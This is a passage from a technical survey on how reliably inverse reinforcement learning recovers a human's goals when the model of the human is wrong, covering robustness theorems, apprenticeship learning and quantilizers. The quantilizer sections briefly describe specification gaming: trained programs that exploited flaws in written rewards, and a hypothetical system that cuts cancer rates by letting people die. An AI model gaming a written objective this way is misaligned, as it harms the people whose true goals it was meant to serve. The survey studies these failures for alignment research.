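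The grocery habit fails this test because the owner most often makes the worse choice. A habit of 0.4 would pass for this owner, but the theorem requires the condition to hold for every reward function the teacher might have. The same habit would mislead the learner about an owner who preferred the new order by only 0.3. To use the theorem here, someone would have to guarantee that the owner's preferences are never that slight.

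By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, and the maximum-causal-entropy model only to a wrong weight α on randomness. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model can get even the best policy wrong if the teacher fits the maximum-causal-entropy model, as in the street of cafés example.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to, even by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate found the result about discounting surprising, since researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely tell afterwards which one a person was using. They noted that their standards require exact agreement. They presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give similar policies, but left that case for later work.

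### How far apart two reward functions are

Telling a near miss from a disaster requires a measure of distance between reward functions. Ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, does not work well for this. Suppose one function gives 1 for a clean kitchen and 0 for a dirty one, and another gives 100 and 0. They are 99 apart, even though both rank the clean kitchen higher. A function that gives 0.01 for the clean kitchen and 0 for the dirty one is only about 0.014 away from one that gives 0 and 0.01, even though they rank the kitchens in opposite order.

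*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a measure called STARC instead. It first replaces each reward function with the smallest function that differs from it only by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes. It then divides that function by its length, which removes the scale. The STARC distance is half the ordinary distance between the two resulting functions. It is 0 if the original functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A function that ranks all policies equally is exactly 0.5 away from any function that does not.

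For example, suppose the owner has three ways to get groceries: repeating the last order (worth 0), a recipe box (0.5) and a trip to the market (1). When the same choice comes up every week, the first step just subtracts the average. After both steps, the true function becomes (−0.71, 0, 0.71). If habit adds 0.5 to repeating, the learner infers (0.5, 0.5, 1), which becomes (−0.41, −0.41, 0.82). The distance from the true function is 0.26, and the market still comes first. If habit adds 1, repeating looks as good as the market and the distance is 0.71, which is larger than if the learner had concluded that the owner had no preference among the three.

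A model is ε-robust to a certain kind of teacher if a learner that uses the model always ends up within ε of the true reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models are ε-robust exactly when the real teacher behaves as the model teacher would if its reward function were changed by no more than ε. The owner with the grocery habit is this kind of teacher, since they act just like a Boltzmann-rational person for whom repeating is worth 1 more. The theorem permits a change proportional to the size of the reward function after the first step, so the same habit may hardly matter for an owner with strong preferences but outweigh the preferences of an owner who barely cares.

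### Small errors with large effects

The theorem gives a complete answer but is hard to apply, so Skalse and Abate also examined particular errors. One is a small difference between the policy the model predicts and the teacher's real policy. They prove that if behaviour changes continuously with reward, as in the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models, no limit on this difference, however strict, guarantees that the STARC distance stays below any given value less than 1.

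This happens because people who are nearly indifferent between two options behave almost identically whichever one they prefer. With β = 1, an owner who prefers filing papers to leaving them by 0.01 files them 50.25% of the time, while an owner with the opposite preference files them 49.75% of the time. The distance between their reward functions is 1, but a learner would need around 150,000 observations to tell the owners apart reliably.

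This result is less alarming for someone who has to bound regret, because an assistant that confuses these two owners loses only 0.01 on each choice. The STARC distance does not depend on how strong preferences are, so a mistake about a faint preference counts as much as a mistake about a kitchen fire. That is reasonable if the scale of the reward function is meaningless, but the scale has meaning for an owner who can say what counts as a serious loss. The result still matters in a house where conditions may change, because an owner who is almost indifferent between two actions now may care a great deal once those actions have other effects.

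The results on discounting are harder to dismiss. Skalse and Abate show that if potential shaping leaves a model's predictions unchanged, as it does for all three standard models, a learner with the wrong discount factor cannot guarantee any distance below 0.5. The only exception is an environment in which actions never affect what happens next. The result holds however close the wrong discount factor is to the right one, so their earlier presumption was wrong in the worst case.

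In the dishwasher example, loading was worth 1.7 to an owner with a discount factor of 0.9 per day. Suppose the learner assumes a factor of 0.89 and settles on a reward of 268.7 for loading and −300 for clean dishes. With that factor, loading is worth 268.7 − 0.89 × 300 = 1.7, so the reward function fits the owner's behaviour. With the correct factor, loading is worth 268.7 − 0.9 × 300 = −1.3.

If the learner has a wrong model of how the teacher expects actions to turn out, the effect is the same, because the learner can again fit the teacher's behaviour with large rewards and penalties that nearly cancel out.

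These errors do harm only if someone uses the reward function in a setting other than the one the learner assumed. An assistant that infers the function with a factor of 0.89 and plans with 0.89 in the same house still gets 1.7 and runs the dishwasher, because the two mistakes cancel. For a Boltzmann-rational teacher this works in general, because the learner has matched the teacher's ranking of actions in every situation. But a function that works only in the original house lacks the main advantage over copying the owner, which is that an assistant can use it somewhere new.

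Restricting which reward functions the learner considers can help here too, if someone can vouch that the true function is among them. But some restrictions work only by making the problem trivial. Skalse and Abate note that if the teacher cares about only one event, a wrong discount factor doesn't matter because the discount factor has no effect on which policies are best. They also point out that it need not be certain that the restricted set contains the true function. If there is a 95% chance that it does, and the learner always picks from that set when it can, a guarantee for the set holds with a probability of at least 95%.

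### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They represent the reward function as a list of numbers, θ, and measure the learner's error as the squared Euclidean distance between the true θ and the inferred one. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the actions the teacher takes, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to the probability the model gives it. The divergence is 0 if the model is exactly right.

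The first theorem is a negative result about actions on a continuous scale, such as turning a heating dial. For any model, any set of observations and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a teacher who stays within that limit of the model in every situation but for whom the squared error is more than half the largest possible. This is true even though the observed actions are the ones this teacher is most likely to take.

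Suppose θ is close to 1 for an owner who likes a warm house and close to 0 for one who likes a cold house, and the learner has seen the owner turn the dial to its maximum once. The learner infers that θ is about 1. But the owner may like a cold house and be very strongly drawn to a narrow range of settings right next to the maximum. If the range is narrow enough, the owner rarely chooses a setting in it, so the divergence is tiny. Hong and colleagues consider such a bias unlikely in practice, because it falls on exactly the actions that happen to be in the data.

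Their second theorem rules these teachers out with a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least a fixed amount c. Roughly, this means that if raising a reward has already made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. If the condition holds for both the real teacher and the model, and only one θ fits the teacher's behaviour best, then

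expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence

Here the divergence is an average over the situations the teacher reaches, calculated at the true θ. The inequality limits the squared error, so halving the limit on the error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The grocery habit meets these conditions. Let θ be the value of a new order minus the value of repeating the old one. The true θ is 0.5 and the learner infers −0.5, so the squared error is 1. The divergence is about 0.12, and c is about 0.15 over this range, so the theorem limits the squared error to about 1.6. The bound is correct and not very loose, but the assistant still chooses the wrong option every week. An inference error proportional to the model's error is harmless only if the model's error is small.

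Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence when the teacher has false beliefs about the environment or is too impatient. If the teacher's discount factor is γ₁, the model's is γ₂, there are A actions and no reward is larger than R, then

divergence ≤ 2 × A × R × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

This limit shrinks to zero as the discount factors approach each other, but it can be far too large to be useful. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it is about 167, yet a divergence of 0.12 was enough to reverse the grocery decision.

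The bound is consistent with the result that no error in the discount factor is tolerable, because it assumes the learner already knows more. Hong and colleagues assume that a single θ fits the data best, which rules out the family of shaped functions that caused the trouble with the dishwasher. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate this assumption, that ordinary distance is a poor measure, and that nobody has shown how often log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first two limitations and give a counterexample to log-concavity, a small grid in which going up is best when the reward is low or high but not in between. An engineer can therefore expect a better model of the owner to give a better estimate if the reward function is known except for a few numbers that behaviour can determine, but not if almost any function is possible.

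Their experiments are of the first type, with a single unknown number. In three small grid worlds, a simulated teacher could go for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and had a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction at each step. The learner had to infer the goal's value, which was between 1 and 4. Some teachers underestimated the risk of slipping, and others were too impatient. In both cases, small divergences went with small errors in the inferred value, and the errors grew less than proportionally to the divergences. The same was true in a spacecraft-landing game, where the unknown number was the position of the landing pad and the learner had 10,000 observations at a time.

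They then collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a program to imitate these people and treated it as the true teacher. The learner's model of the teacher began as a near-perfect pilot, and the team gradually mixed in the imitation program's behavior. The error in the inferred position fell as the model improved, with no sign that a small error in the model could have a severe effect.

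This is encouraging evidence, because the mistakes were real and the team knew the right answer. But each new model blended the old one with the true policy, so every change moved the model directly towards that policy. An engineer who adds impatience to a model of a household does not know whether the change is in the right direction, and may correct one bias while leaving another that had been cancelling it out.

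Hong and colleagues do not bound how badly an assistant would perform with the learned reward function, because without knowing where the assistant will work, they cannot rule out an environment where a small disagreement about rewards causes a large loss.

### Trying to get the teacher right

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan had already studied which wrong assumption about a human teacher is safest. A literal teacher just does the task, while a pedagogic teacher chooses actions that will help the learner understand. Suppose an owner washes three plates only because they are nearest. A learner that assumes the owner is pedagogic may conclude that the owner does not want the pans washed, since a good teacher would have included one.

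Milli and Dragan proved that a literal reading is the more robust choice when the teacher and learner share a goal. Their proof starts with a literal teacher and a learner that responds as well as possible to that teacher. If the teacher becomes pedagogic by choosing the best actions for this learner, the result cannot get worse. If the learner starts to expect lessons while the teacher remains literal, the result cannot improve, because the learner was already responding in the best way. Their experiments with human data supported the theory. The argument covers only these two kinds of teacher, so it does not apply to the grocery owner, who is neither.

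The learner can also be wrong about what the teacher could have done. An owner who microwaves dinner because the oven is broken looks like someone who prefers microwaved food if the learner assumes the oven works. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Dragan, studies this problem. Skalse and Abate describe the effects reported in that paper as catastrophic in some cases.

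In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn a teacher's biases from data instead of assuming them. They trained a neural network to imitate how the teacher plans, using simulated teachers with biases such as impatience and overconfidence. Behaviour alone cannot show which actions reflect what the teacher wants and which reflect how the teacher plans, so they had to add an assumption. One version gave the learner the true reward function for some tasks, and the other started from the assumption that the teacher was close to optimal. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less exactly than a standard algorithm, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They concluded that learners would need some knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

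Later work has mostly followed that advice. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan measured how much it helps a learner to know its teacher's bias. They simulated teachers with various biases and compared a learner that knew the bias with one that always assumed Boltzmann-rationality with β = 10. Using the wrong model harmed learning far more than any difference between the biases did. In one of their examples, a teacher who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward without seeing a better one further away. The Boltzmann learner concludes that the nearby reward cannot be much worse than the distant one. Hong and colleagues summarise the work as showing that a learner that knows the type of irrationality can learn more from a biased teacher than from an optimal one. The learner could be told the exact bias only because the teachers were simulated.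 Nobody can do that for a real owner, whose biases may also change from one task to the next.

### Teachers who are only slightly mistaken

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct bound on performance for teachers who are nearly right. The learner chooses among several environments, such as kitchens with different layouts, and watches the teacher do the same task in each. It first goes through all of them in turn, then picks those expected to reduce its remaining uncertainty most. If the teacher fits the model, the loss from using the learned reward function shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In simulations, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

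An appendix deals with teachers who do not quite fit. It assumes that the teacher behaves exactly like a model teacher with a slightly different reward function, the same condition that appeared in the theory of robustness. Let ε be the most that the teacher loses, by their own true values, in any of the environments. Then

loss from using the learned function ≤ C × (usual learning error + ε)

where C is a constant. The learning error shrinks with more demonstrations, but ε stays. The assistant does about as well as its teacher, up to the constant, and no amount of data will make the bound better than that.

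The bound also applies when the learner misjudges the teacher's β. This error causes a small loss because Villin and colleagues include a bonus for randomness in the value of a policy, and a reward function on the wrong scale upsets the balance between reward and bonus. The teacher's loss grows with the square of the relative error, so misjudging β by 20% causes up to four times the loss of misjudging it by 10%.

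Two details limit how useful the bound is for a real household. First, working through the proof gives a factor of about 16 in front of ε, so a teacher who loses 0.01 per demonstration adds up to 0.16 to the bound. Second, the teacher's apparent reward function must be extremely close to the true one, and how close depends on the length of the task and on β. In the paper's experiments, demonstrations last 100 steps and β is 20, so the two functions may differ by no more than about 0.000005 in the directions that the data reveal, when the whole list of rewards can have length 1. Real teachers will rarely be that accurate. The method may well work despite larger mistakes, but the proof does not cover them.

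### Estimating the error for a real teacher

An engineer can find some errors in a model by checking how well it predicts the owner's next choices, but a model can predict well and still be wrong. The learner that was misled by the grocery habit, for example, correctly predicts that the owner will repeat the order in 62% of weeks.

A better test uses tasks with a known goal. The engineer could pay the owner to plan a week of meals for the lowest possible cost, run the learner on the owner's decisions, and check whether it infers that only cost matters. Any difference between the inferred goal and the assigned one directly measures the error in the learned reward function. The test also makes the bound of Hong and colleagues usable, because their divergence has to be calculated at the true reward function, which the engineer knows only for tasks like this. However, people may pursue an assigned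 goal differently from their own, for example by comparing prices carefully in a paid test but not when they are tired at the end of a workday.

The engineer can measure some biases by changing the situation and observing the owner's choices. Suppose the grocery site preselects last week's order in half of the weeks, chosen at random, and a new order in the others. If the owner tends to accept whatever is preselected, they will choose the new order 38% of the time when last week's order is preselected and 82% of the time when the new one is. With β = 1, the logarithms of the odds are −0.5 and 1.5. Their average, 0.5, is the owner's real preference for a new order, and half their difference, 1, is the strength of the habit. After 100 orders under each condition, the margin of error on the preference would be about ±0.32, which is small enough to show that the owner prefers the new order.

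This experiment still needs assumptions. It would not detect an attachment to familiar brands that is unrelated to what the site preselects. It also treats the effect of preselection as an error, although an owner may value not having to think about groceries. Treating it as an error is a fairly modest normative assumption, which the owner can consider and accept or reject.

When no experiment is possible, the engineer can repeat the inference under every assumption that seems plausible and see whether the recommended policy changes. In the grocery example, the recommendation changes when the habit's strength reaches 0.5, so the engineer only needs to know whether the strength is above or below 0.5. Skalse and Abate cite research in which estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary fairly widely, so the engineer should try a wide range of discount factors. The engineer should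 also test each learned function in any new setting where the assistant will use it.

The engineer can include the result in a guarantee as an explicit assumption, such as "habits distort the comparison between any two of the owner's options by at most 0.1". If that is true and the learner's model is otherwise right, an assistant that always takes the option that looks best loses at most 0.1 per decision, or 36.5 over a year of daily decisions. The bound holds only for the conditions in which the engineer measured the habit. If the owner takes a new job and starts ordering groceries at midnight, the engineer has to measure the habit again.

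## Guarantees that hold for every reward in a known class

An engineer who bounds an owner's habits has to measure them again whenever the owner's life changes. The engineer can avoid these measurements by not trying to find the owner's exact reward function. The learner then needs a class of reward functions that contains the true one, and a policy that performs acceptably under every function in the class. The assistant that left loose papers alone had such a policy, because it lost at most 0.2 a day with either of two possible owners. Most useful classes contain infinitely many reward functions, so a proof has to cover them all at once.

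### Matching the teacher's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took driving as their example. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. Listing what matters, such as speed and the distance to the next car, is easier than giving each item a weight. Each item on the list is a feature, a number between 0 and 1 that describes a situation. Their class contains every weighted sum of k known features:

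R(s) = w₁ × φ₁(s) + … + wₖ × φₖ(s)

The weights are unknown, but their sizes add up to at most 1.

For any policy, one can add up each feature over time, with later steps counting for less, and average over chance. This gives a list of k totals, μ. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its totals. Suppose the learner finds a policy whose totals are within ε of the teacher's, in ordinary distance. Then

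|value of policy − value of teacher| = |w · (μ − μ_teacher)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ − μ_teacher‖ ≤ 1 × ε

The dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results, and ‖w‖ is the length of the list w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which holds for any two lists. The second holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 have a length of at most 1.

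For example, suppose the owner's totals are 5 for clean kitchens and 2 for quiet evenings, and the assistant's are 4.9 and 2.1. The differences are −0.1 and 0.1, so the distance is √0.02, or about 0.14. The assistant does at most 0.14 worse than the owner for every list of weights with length at most 1. The loss is largest when the owner likes clean kitchens as strongly as they dislike quiet evenings, and it is zero when the owner gives both features the same weight.

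This proof does not depend on why the teacher behaves as they do. The teacher may be impatient or forgetful, and β may be unknown. In the grocery example, a learner that matches the owner's totals loses about 0.31 a week, the same as the owner, while the learner that assumed the Boltzmann model lost 0.5.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a matching policy by first looking for the weights under which the teacher outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until no weights give the teacher a margin of more than ε. Some random mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the teacher's totals. This holds even if the weights it finds are nothing like the owner's, so partial identifiability doesn't weaken the guarantee.

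The assistant draws one policy from the mixture at the start and follows it from then on. If the owner orders a takeaway on 73% of evenings, the assistant might have a 73% chance of ordering every night and a 27% chance of cooking every night. This matches the owner's average, but the owner gets only one of the two outcomes. If each evening starts afresh, the assistant can draw a new policy every evening. Abbeel and Ng also suggest that a designer could look through the collected policies and choose one.

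The learner has to estimate the teacher's totals from demonstrations. For the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ, Abbeel and Ng prove that it is enough to have

2k / (ε × (1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where ε × (1 − γ) is the allowed loss per step. With ten features, an allowed loss of 0.1 per step and 95% confidence, this comes to about 12,000 complete demonstrations. Much less data can be enough in practice. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including one that tried to hit as many cars as possible, and the learned policies recognisably imitated all five. Nobody had written a true reward function for these styles, so the researchers could only compare totals and watch the cars.

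In the most careful style, the demonstrator never hit another car, while the learned policy averaged 0.0001 on the collision feature. Because the weights are limited, this difference can be serious even though it changes the reward very little. If someone minds collisions 10,000 times as much as being in the wrong lane, the collision weight is at most 1, so the lane weight is at most 0.0001. An average of 0.0001 on collisions is then as bad for this person as driving in the wrong lane all the time. To be useful to them, a guarantee must allow a loss well below 0.0001. Reducing the allowed loss from 0.1 to 0.0001 multiplies the required number of demonstrations by a million.

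### What the list of features leaves out

Suppose the list has features for a clean kitchen and a quiet evening but none for the cat. The assistant can match both totals exactly while the cat goes hungry. Abbeel and Ng note that the possible loss grows in proportion to the largest reward that the features fail to explain. If the unexplained reward never exceeds ρ in size, the owner may earn up to ρ per step more than the features account for and the assistant up to ρ less, which adds 2ρ per step to the bound. However, someone who forgot to include the cat in the list is likely to set ρ too low as well.

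A list of features can also include everything that matters but leave out how the features combine. Suppose the baby naps on half of all afternoons, and the owner vacuums on the other half. An assistant that vacuums only during naps can match the owner's totals for both vacuuming and naps. Ruling this out requires a separate feature for vacuuming during a nap.

The obvious reply is to make the list of features longer, which may require fewer extra demonstrations than Abbeel and Ng's formula suggests. Under their formula, going from 10 features to 100 raises the number of demonstrations from about 12,000 to 166,000. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, give a bound for their own algorithm that rises only from about 10,800 to 14,900. They believe the same analysis would work for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. An engineer who is unsure whether a feature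 matters should therefore usually include it. Asking the owner what is missing from a list also demands less of them than asking them to approve a table of weights.

Abbeel and Ng point out that a separate feature for every combination of situation and action would cover every possible reward function. But a house described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million situations. A reward function that gives 1 point to half of them has a vector of weights with a length (Euclidean norm) of about 700 instead of 1, which makes the bound on the loss 700 times as large. The engineer still has to judge which combinations matter.

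### Doing better than the teacher

If a learner matches its teacher, its regret is at most the teacher's regret plus ε. This guarantees little when the teacher does badly. An owner who hates leaving dishes in the sink but does so four nights out of five would get an assistant that does the same. Syed and Schapire point out that the bound works in both directions, so the learner must do almost as badly as a poor teacher.

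Their remedy is to use one more fact about the owner, the sign of each weight. Someone has to say whether more of a feature is good or bad, but not how good or how bad. Reversing the bad features makes every weight zero or positive, and the weights add up to 1. Syed and Schapire then treat learning as a game. The learner chooses a policy, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst compared with the teacher. The learner's guaranteed advantage is

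v = max over policies of [ min over weights of w · (μ − μ_teacher) ]

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the policy gains least over the teacher, so v is the largest margin by which a single policy can beat the teacher on every feature.

This advantage is never negative. By a theorem of John von Neumann, the outcome is the same if the opponent chooses first. The learner can then respond with the best policy for the chosen weights, which is at least as good as the teacher's.

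Suppose the owner has a clean kitchen on 20% of mornings and a quiet house on 60% of evenings, and the assistant could achieve 90% and 70%. The gains are 0.7 and 0.1. If the owner likes both features, the assistant does better than the owner by at least 0.1 a day, however the owner divides a total weight of 1 between them.

Choosing the signs is a normative assumption, though one that is easy to defend for clean kitchens. Some features, such as temperature, have no single sign because warmer is better only up to a point. The engineer would have to replace "temperature" with "distance from the temperature the owner likes". If nobody knows a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its reverse. Doing this for every feature reduces the guaranteed advantage to zero, and the learner goes back to imitating.

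They tested the method in a driving simulator with features for speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions. One teacher drove slowly and tried to crash, hitting other cars 2.23 times a second. The learner drove at medium speed without hitting anything. Another teacher drove at top speed and ignored the traffic, with 1.1 collisions a second. The learner also drove at top speed and had 0.5 collisions a second, because the guarantee covers people who care only about speed, and for them anything slower would be worse than the teacher.

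Syed and Schapire also ran the algorithm with no teacher, so that it maximised its result under the worst possible weights. The car drove at medium speed and never crashed. For someone who minds crashes much more than slow driving, the learner did better with no teacher than with the fast teacher. Three features with obvious signs were enough here, but are unlikely to be enough in a real house.

Both methods assume that the learner knows what its actions lead to. Syed and Schapire sketch a cautious alternative, in which the learner treats any action the teacher rarely took in a given situation as if it led to a dead end. This keeps the learner away from untested actions, but the number of demonstrations their bound requires grows with the cube of the number of situations.

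Data from other teachers can narrow the class instead. Under the 2026 method of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, the declared limit on one owner's shortfall did not establish whether takeaways or cooking was better. An assistant that copies this owner by ordering on 73% of evenings loses at most 0.1 either way, and no other mixture has a better guarantee. Once a second teacher's data show that takeaways are at most 0.02 worse than cooking, ordering every night loses at most 0.02, so the assistant no longer has to copy the first owner's mistakes.

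### Counting surprises

An assistant in a real house gets new tasks all the time, and a teacher's totals in one task may not help with the next. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) divide the reward in each task into a known part specific to that task, such as getting the shopping done, and an unknown part, θ, that stays the same in every task, such as not annoying the neighbours. Their class contains every θ made up of d numbers between −1 and 1.

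Before each task, the learner proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best policy. Amin and colleagues prove that however long the sequence of tasks, and even if an adversary picks them, the number of surprises is at most

2d(d + 1) × ln(4√d / ε)

With ten numbers and ε = 0.1, this allows 1,064 surprises. Making the standard ten times stricter raises the limit only to 1,571.

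The learner keeps a region of values that θ might have and acts as if the centre of the region, c, were the truth. When a surprise occurs, the person's policy is better than the learner's by more than ε according to the true θ, but no better according to c. The known task reward cancels out of this comparison, which leaves

(θ − c) · (x_person − x_learner) > ε

where each x lists the totals of a policy. The true θ must therefore lie on one side of a plane through the centre, and the learner discards everything on the other side. It encloses what is left in the smallest possible ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and acts on the new centre. With ten numbers, each surprise shrinks the volume by at least 4%. The learner never discards values very close to the true θ, so the region cannot shrink forever, and the surprises have to stop.

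Amin and colleagues show that an adversary can force any learning algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × ln(1/ε).

The bound limits how many surprises there are, but not when they happen or how bad they are. The last one might come after twenty years without any, the first time a task involves a gas bottle. If the owner judges each plan before the assistant carries it out, a bad plan does no damage, but the owner must be able to tell from the plan when it is more than ε short of the best. Amin and colleagues argue that a shortfall the person does not notice should arguably not count as a mistake. This is reasonable for a minor shortfall, such as a dull dinner, but much less so for a dangerous one, such as a slow gas leak.

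The proof also requires every demonstration to be optimal. If an owner replaces a good new grocery order with last week's out of habit, the learner can discard the true θ, and the algorithm has no step that restores it. In this respect, the method requires more from the teacher than feature matching does.

Amin and colleagues do relax another requirement, that the owner see a plan's average result. An owner usually sees only one run, which luck may have spoiled. In their version for this case, the owner watches each action and demonstrates from the point where the assistant went wrong. The learner pools several corrections before each update to average out the effects of chance. With ten possible situations, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it pools 34 corrections.

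The learner needs far less help if it can choose the tasks. It can change the known reward for staying in a situation until the person switches from staying to leaving, and each demonstration halves the range of possible values. Seven optimal demonstrations are enough to find every number in θ to within 0.01. This works only in an artificial environment where the person can stay in any situation or leave for a neutral one, and only if the person chooses correctly even when the difference in reward is tiny.

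### Choosing among trusted actions

Even a long list of features cannot include every way of doing harm. Jessica Taylor proposed a method, the "quantilizer", whose bound covers any harm, as long as there is some behaviour that people already trust. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, the quantilizer takes a distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, ranks them by a written reward function, and picks at random from the top few per cent.

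Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted behaviour, and let q be the fraction that the quantilizer keeps. Keeping the best fraction q and sampling from it in the original proportions makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so its new probability P(a) is at most p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and harm is never negative, then

Σ P(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted behaviour

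Nobody has to know c for this to be true.

Suppose the assistant has a record of 1,000 dinners that the owner cooked, one of which started a fire. If a fire counts as a harm of 1, the trusted behaviour has an expected harm of 0.001. The assistant scores the dinners for taste and speed and repeats one of the best ten at random, so q is 0.01 and its expected harm is at most 0.1. The expected harm is 0.1 if the dinner that started the fire is among the best ten, perhaps because frying on full heat made it quick, and 0 otherwise.

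A quantilizer scores at least as high by the written reward as any other rule with the same guarantee for every harm function. If a rule made some action a more likely than p(a)/q, the guarantee would fail for a harm function that counts only that action. Within this limit, a rule scores highest by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

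MIRI gives the example of a system told to cure cancer. Cancer rates would also fall if more people died of other diseases, and a system that only maximises its written goal might cause those deaths. A person would almost never do this, and a quantilizer based on human behaviour is at most 1/q times as likely as a person to do it.

### When trusted behaviour is not good enough

The quantilizer needs no model of the teacher's mistakes, but it requires the assumption that the trusted behaviour does little harm on average. *When to use quantilization* argues that this is reasonable to expect because teachers may forget to mention some failures in a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The argument is weaker for rare disasters, because a teacher may never have experienced one.

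The chance of a rare disaster is also hard to measure. If an owner has cooked 3,000 dinners without a fire, they can be 95% confident only that the chance of a fire at each dinner is below about 1 in 1,000. With q = 0.01, the bound then allows a fire on one evening in ten. If better records put the chance at 1 in 100,000, the bound still allows a fire about every three years. A larger q is safer, and q = 0.5 at most doubles the harm, but the assistant's dinners are then little better than typical ones. The engineer could also remove every dinner that violates a signed list of forbidden harms before the assistant ranks the rest.

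MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated decisions. If the harm from separate decisions adds up, the factor stays at 1/q, but some harms come from combinations. Suppose the owner cleans the kitchen with bleach on one day in eight and, independently, cleans the bathroom with an acid descaler on one day in eight. The two together produce a poisonous gas, and the owner uses both on one day in 64. If these are the most effective routines, an assistant that chooses from the best eighth of the owner's routines for each room separately will use both every day, which multiplies the harm by 64.

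The assistant can instead rank whole days, or whole years, and keep the best fraction of those. The factor is then 1/q for the whole period, but the assistant improves less. Suppose dinner scores vary independently from day to day and roughly follow a bell curve. Choosing from the best 1% each evening makes the average dinner about 2.7 standard deviations better than the owner's, while choosing from the best 1% of whole years makes it only about 0.14 better.

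MIRI mentions another weakness, which arises when ordinary actions have very good or very bad results. Suppose an owner's share deals each gain or lose £1,000 with equal probability. The expected harm is £500 a deal, which the expected gains cancel out. With q = 0.1, the bound allows an expected harm of £5,000 a deal. No deal can lose more than £1,000, so the bound rules nothing out. It also doesn't guarantee that the assistant will keep the gains.

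Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee also depends on the kind of error in the written reward function. He splits the true reward into a written part, U, and a hidden part, I. If I averages at least −k under the trusted behaviour and is never larger than some number m, then

true reward ≥ average of U under the quantilizer − k/q − m × (1 − q)/q

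When m is 0, the written function leaves out only harms, and the bound reduces to Taylor's. Now suppose it also leaves out something good, such as the owner's usual phone call to a friend while cooking, which is worth 1. With q = 0.01, the last term is 99. The good evenings can offset a serious harm in the average. A hidden reward of 1 on 99% of evenings and −99 on the other 1% averages 0, and the quantilizer may select exactly that 1%.

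Carey proves that if the hidden part has a lower limit but no upper one, either maximising the written function or copying the trusted behaviour gives a better guarantee than anything in between. If it has neither limit, only exact copying has a guarantee. An engineer planning to use a quantilizer should therefore write a function that overrates some actions rather than one that underrates them, for example by including every benefit they can think of.

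Carey also ran experiments on three simulated tasks. A program trained to maximise the written reward exploited its flaws in all three, and the quantilizers achieved a higher true reward. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer clearly beat imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. These results suggest that approximation errors can cancel out the benefit. They don't contradict the theorem, because the programs learned from a limited number of recorded runs and only approximated a true quantilizer.

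The trusted behaviour may come from a program that imitates people. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes an AI system that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a person does. When it imitates a person filling in the grid, it usually gets the puzzle wrong, so a quantilizer based on that imitation will rarely solve the puzzle. The quantilizer can make any result, good or harmful, at most 1/q times as likely as it is under the imitation. If the imitation succeeds once in a million attempts and q is 0.01, the quantilizer succeeds at most once in 10,000. The limit therefore stops the system from using a method that works.

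## Guarantees from handing some decisions to the teacher

A quantilizer has to stay close to trusted behaviour in every decision, including the many in which it could safely do better. An assistant could instead act on its own when it is confident and leave the decision to its owner when it is not. The owner then handles the risky decision, and their choice gives the assistant evidence about what they want.

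Kosoy turned this idea into a theorem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, the learner either acts or delegates to the teacher, who picks an action that the learner sees. The learner never receives a reward signal. It starts with a list of hypotheses, each describing a possible environment, a possible reward function and how the teacher would behave given both.

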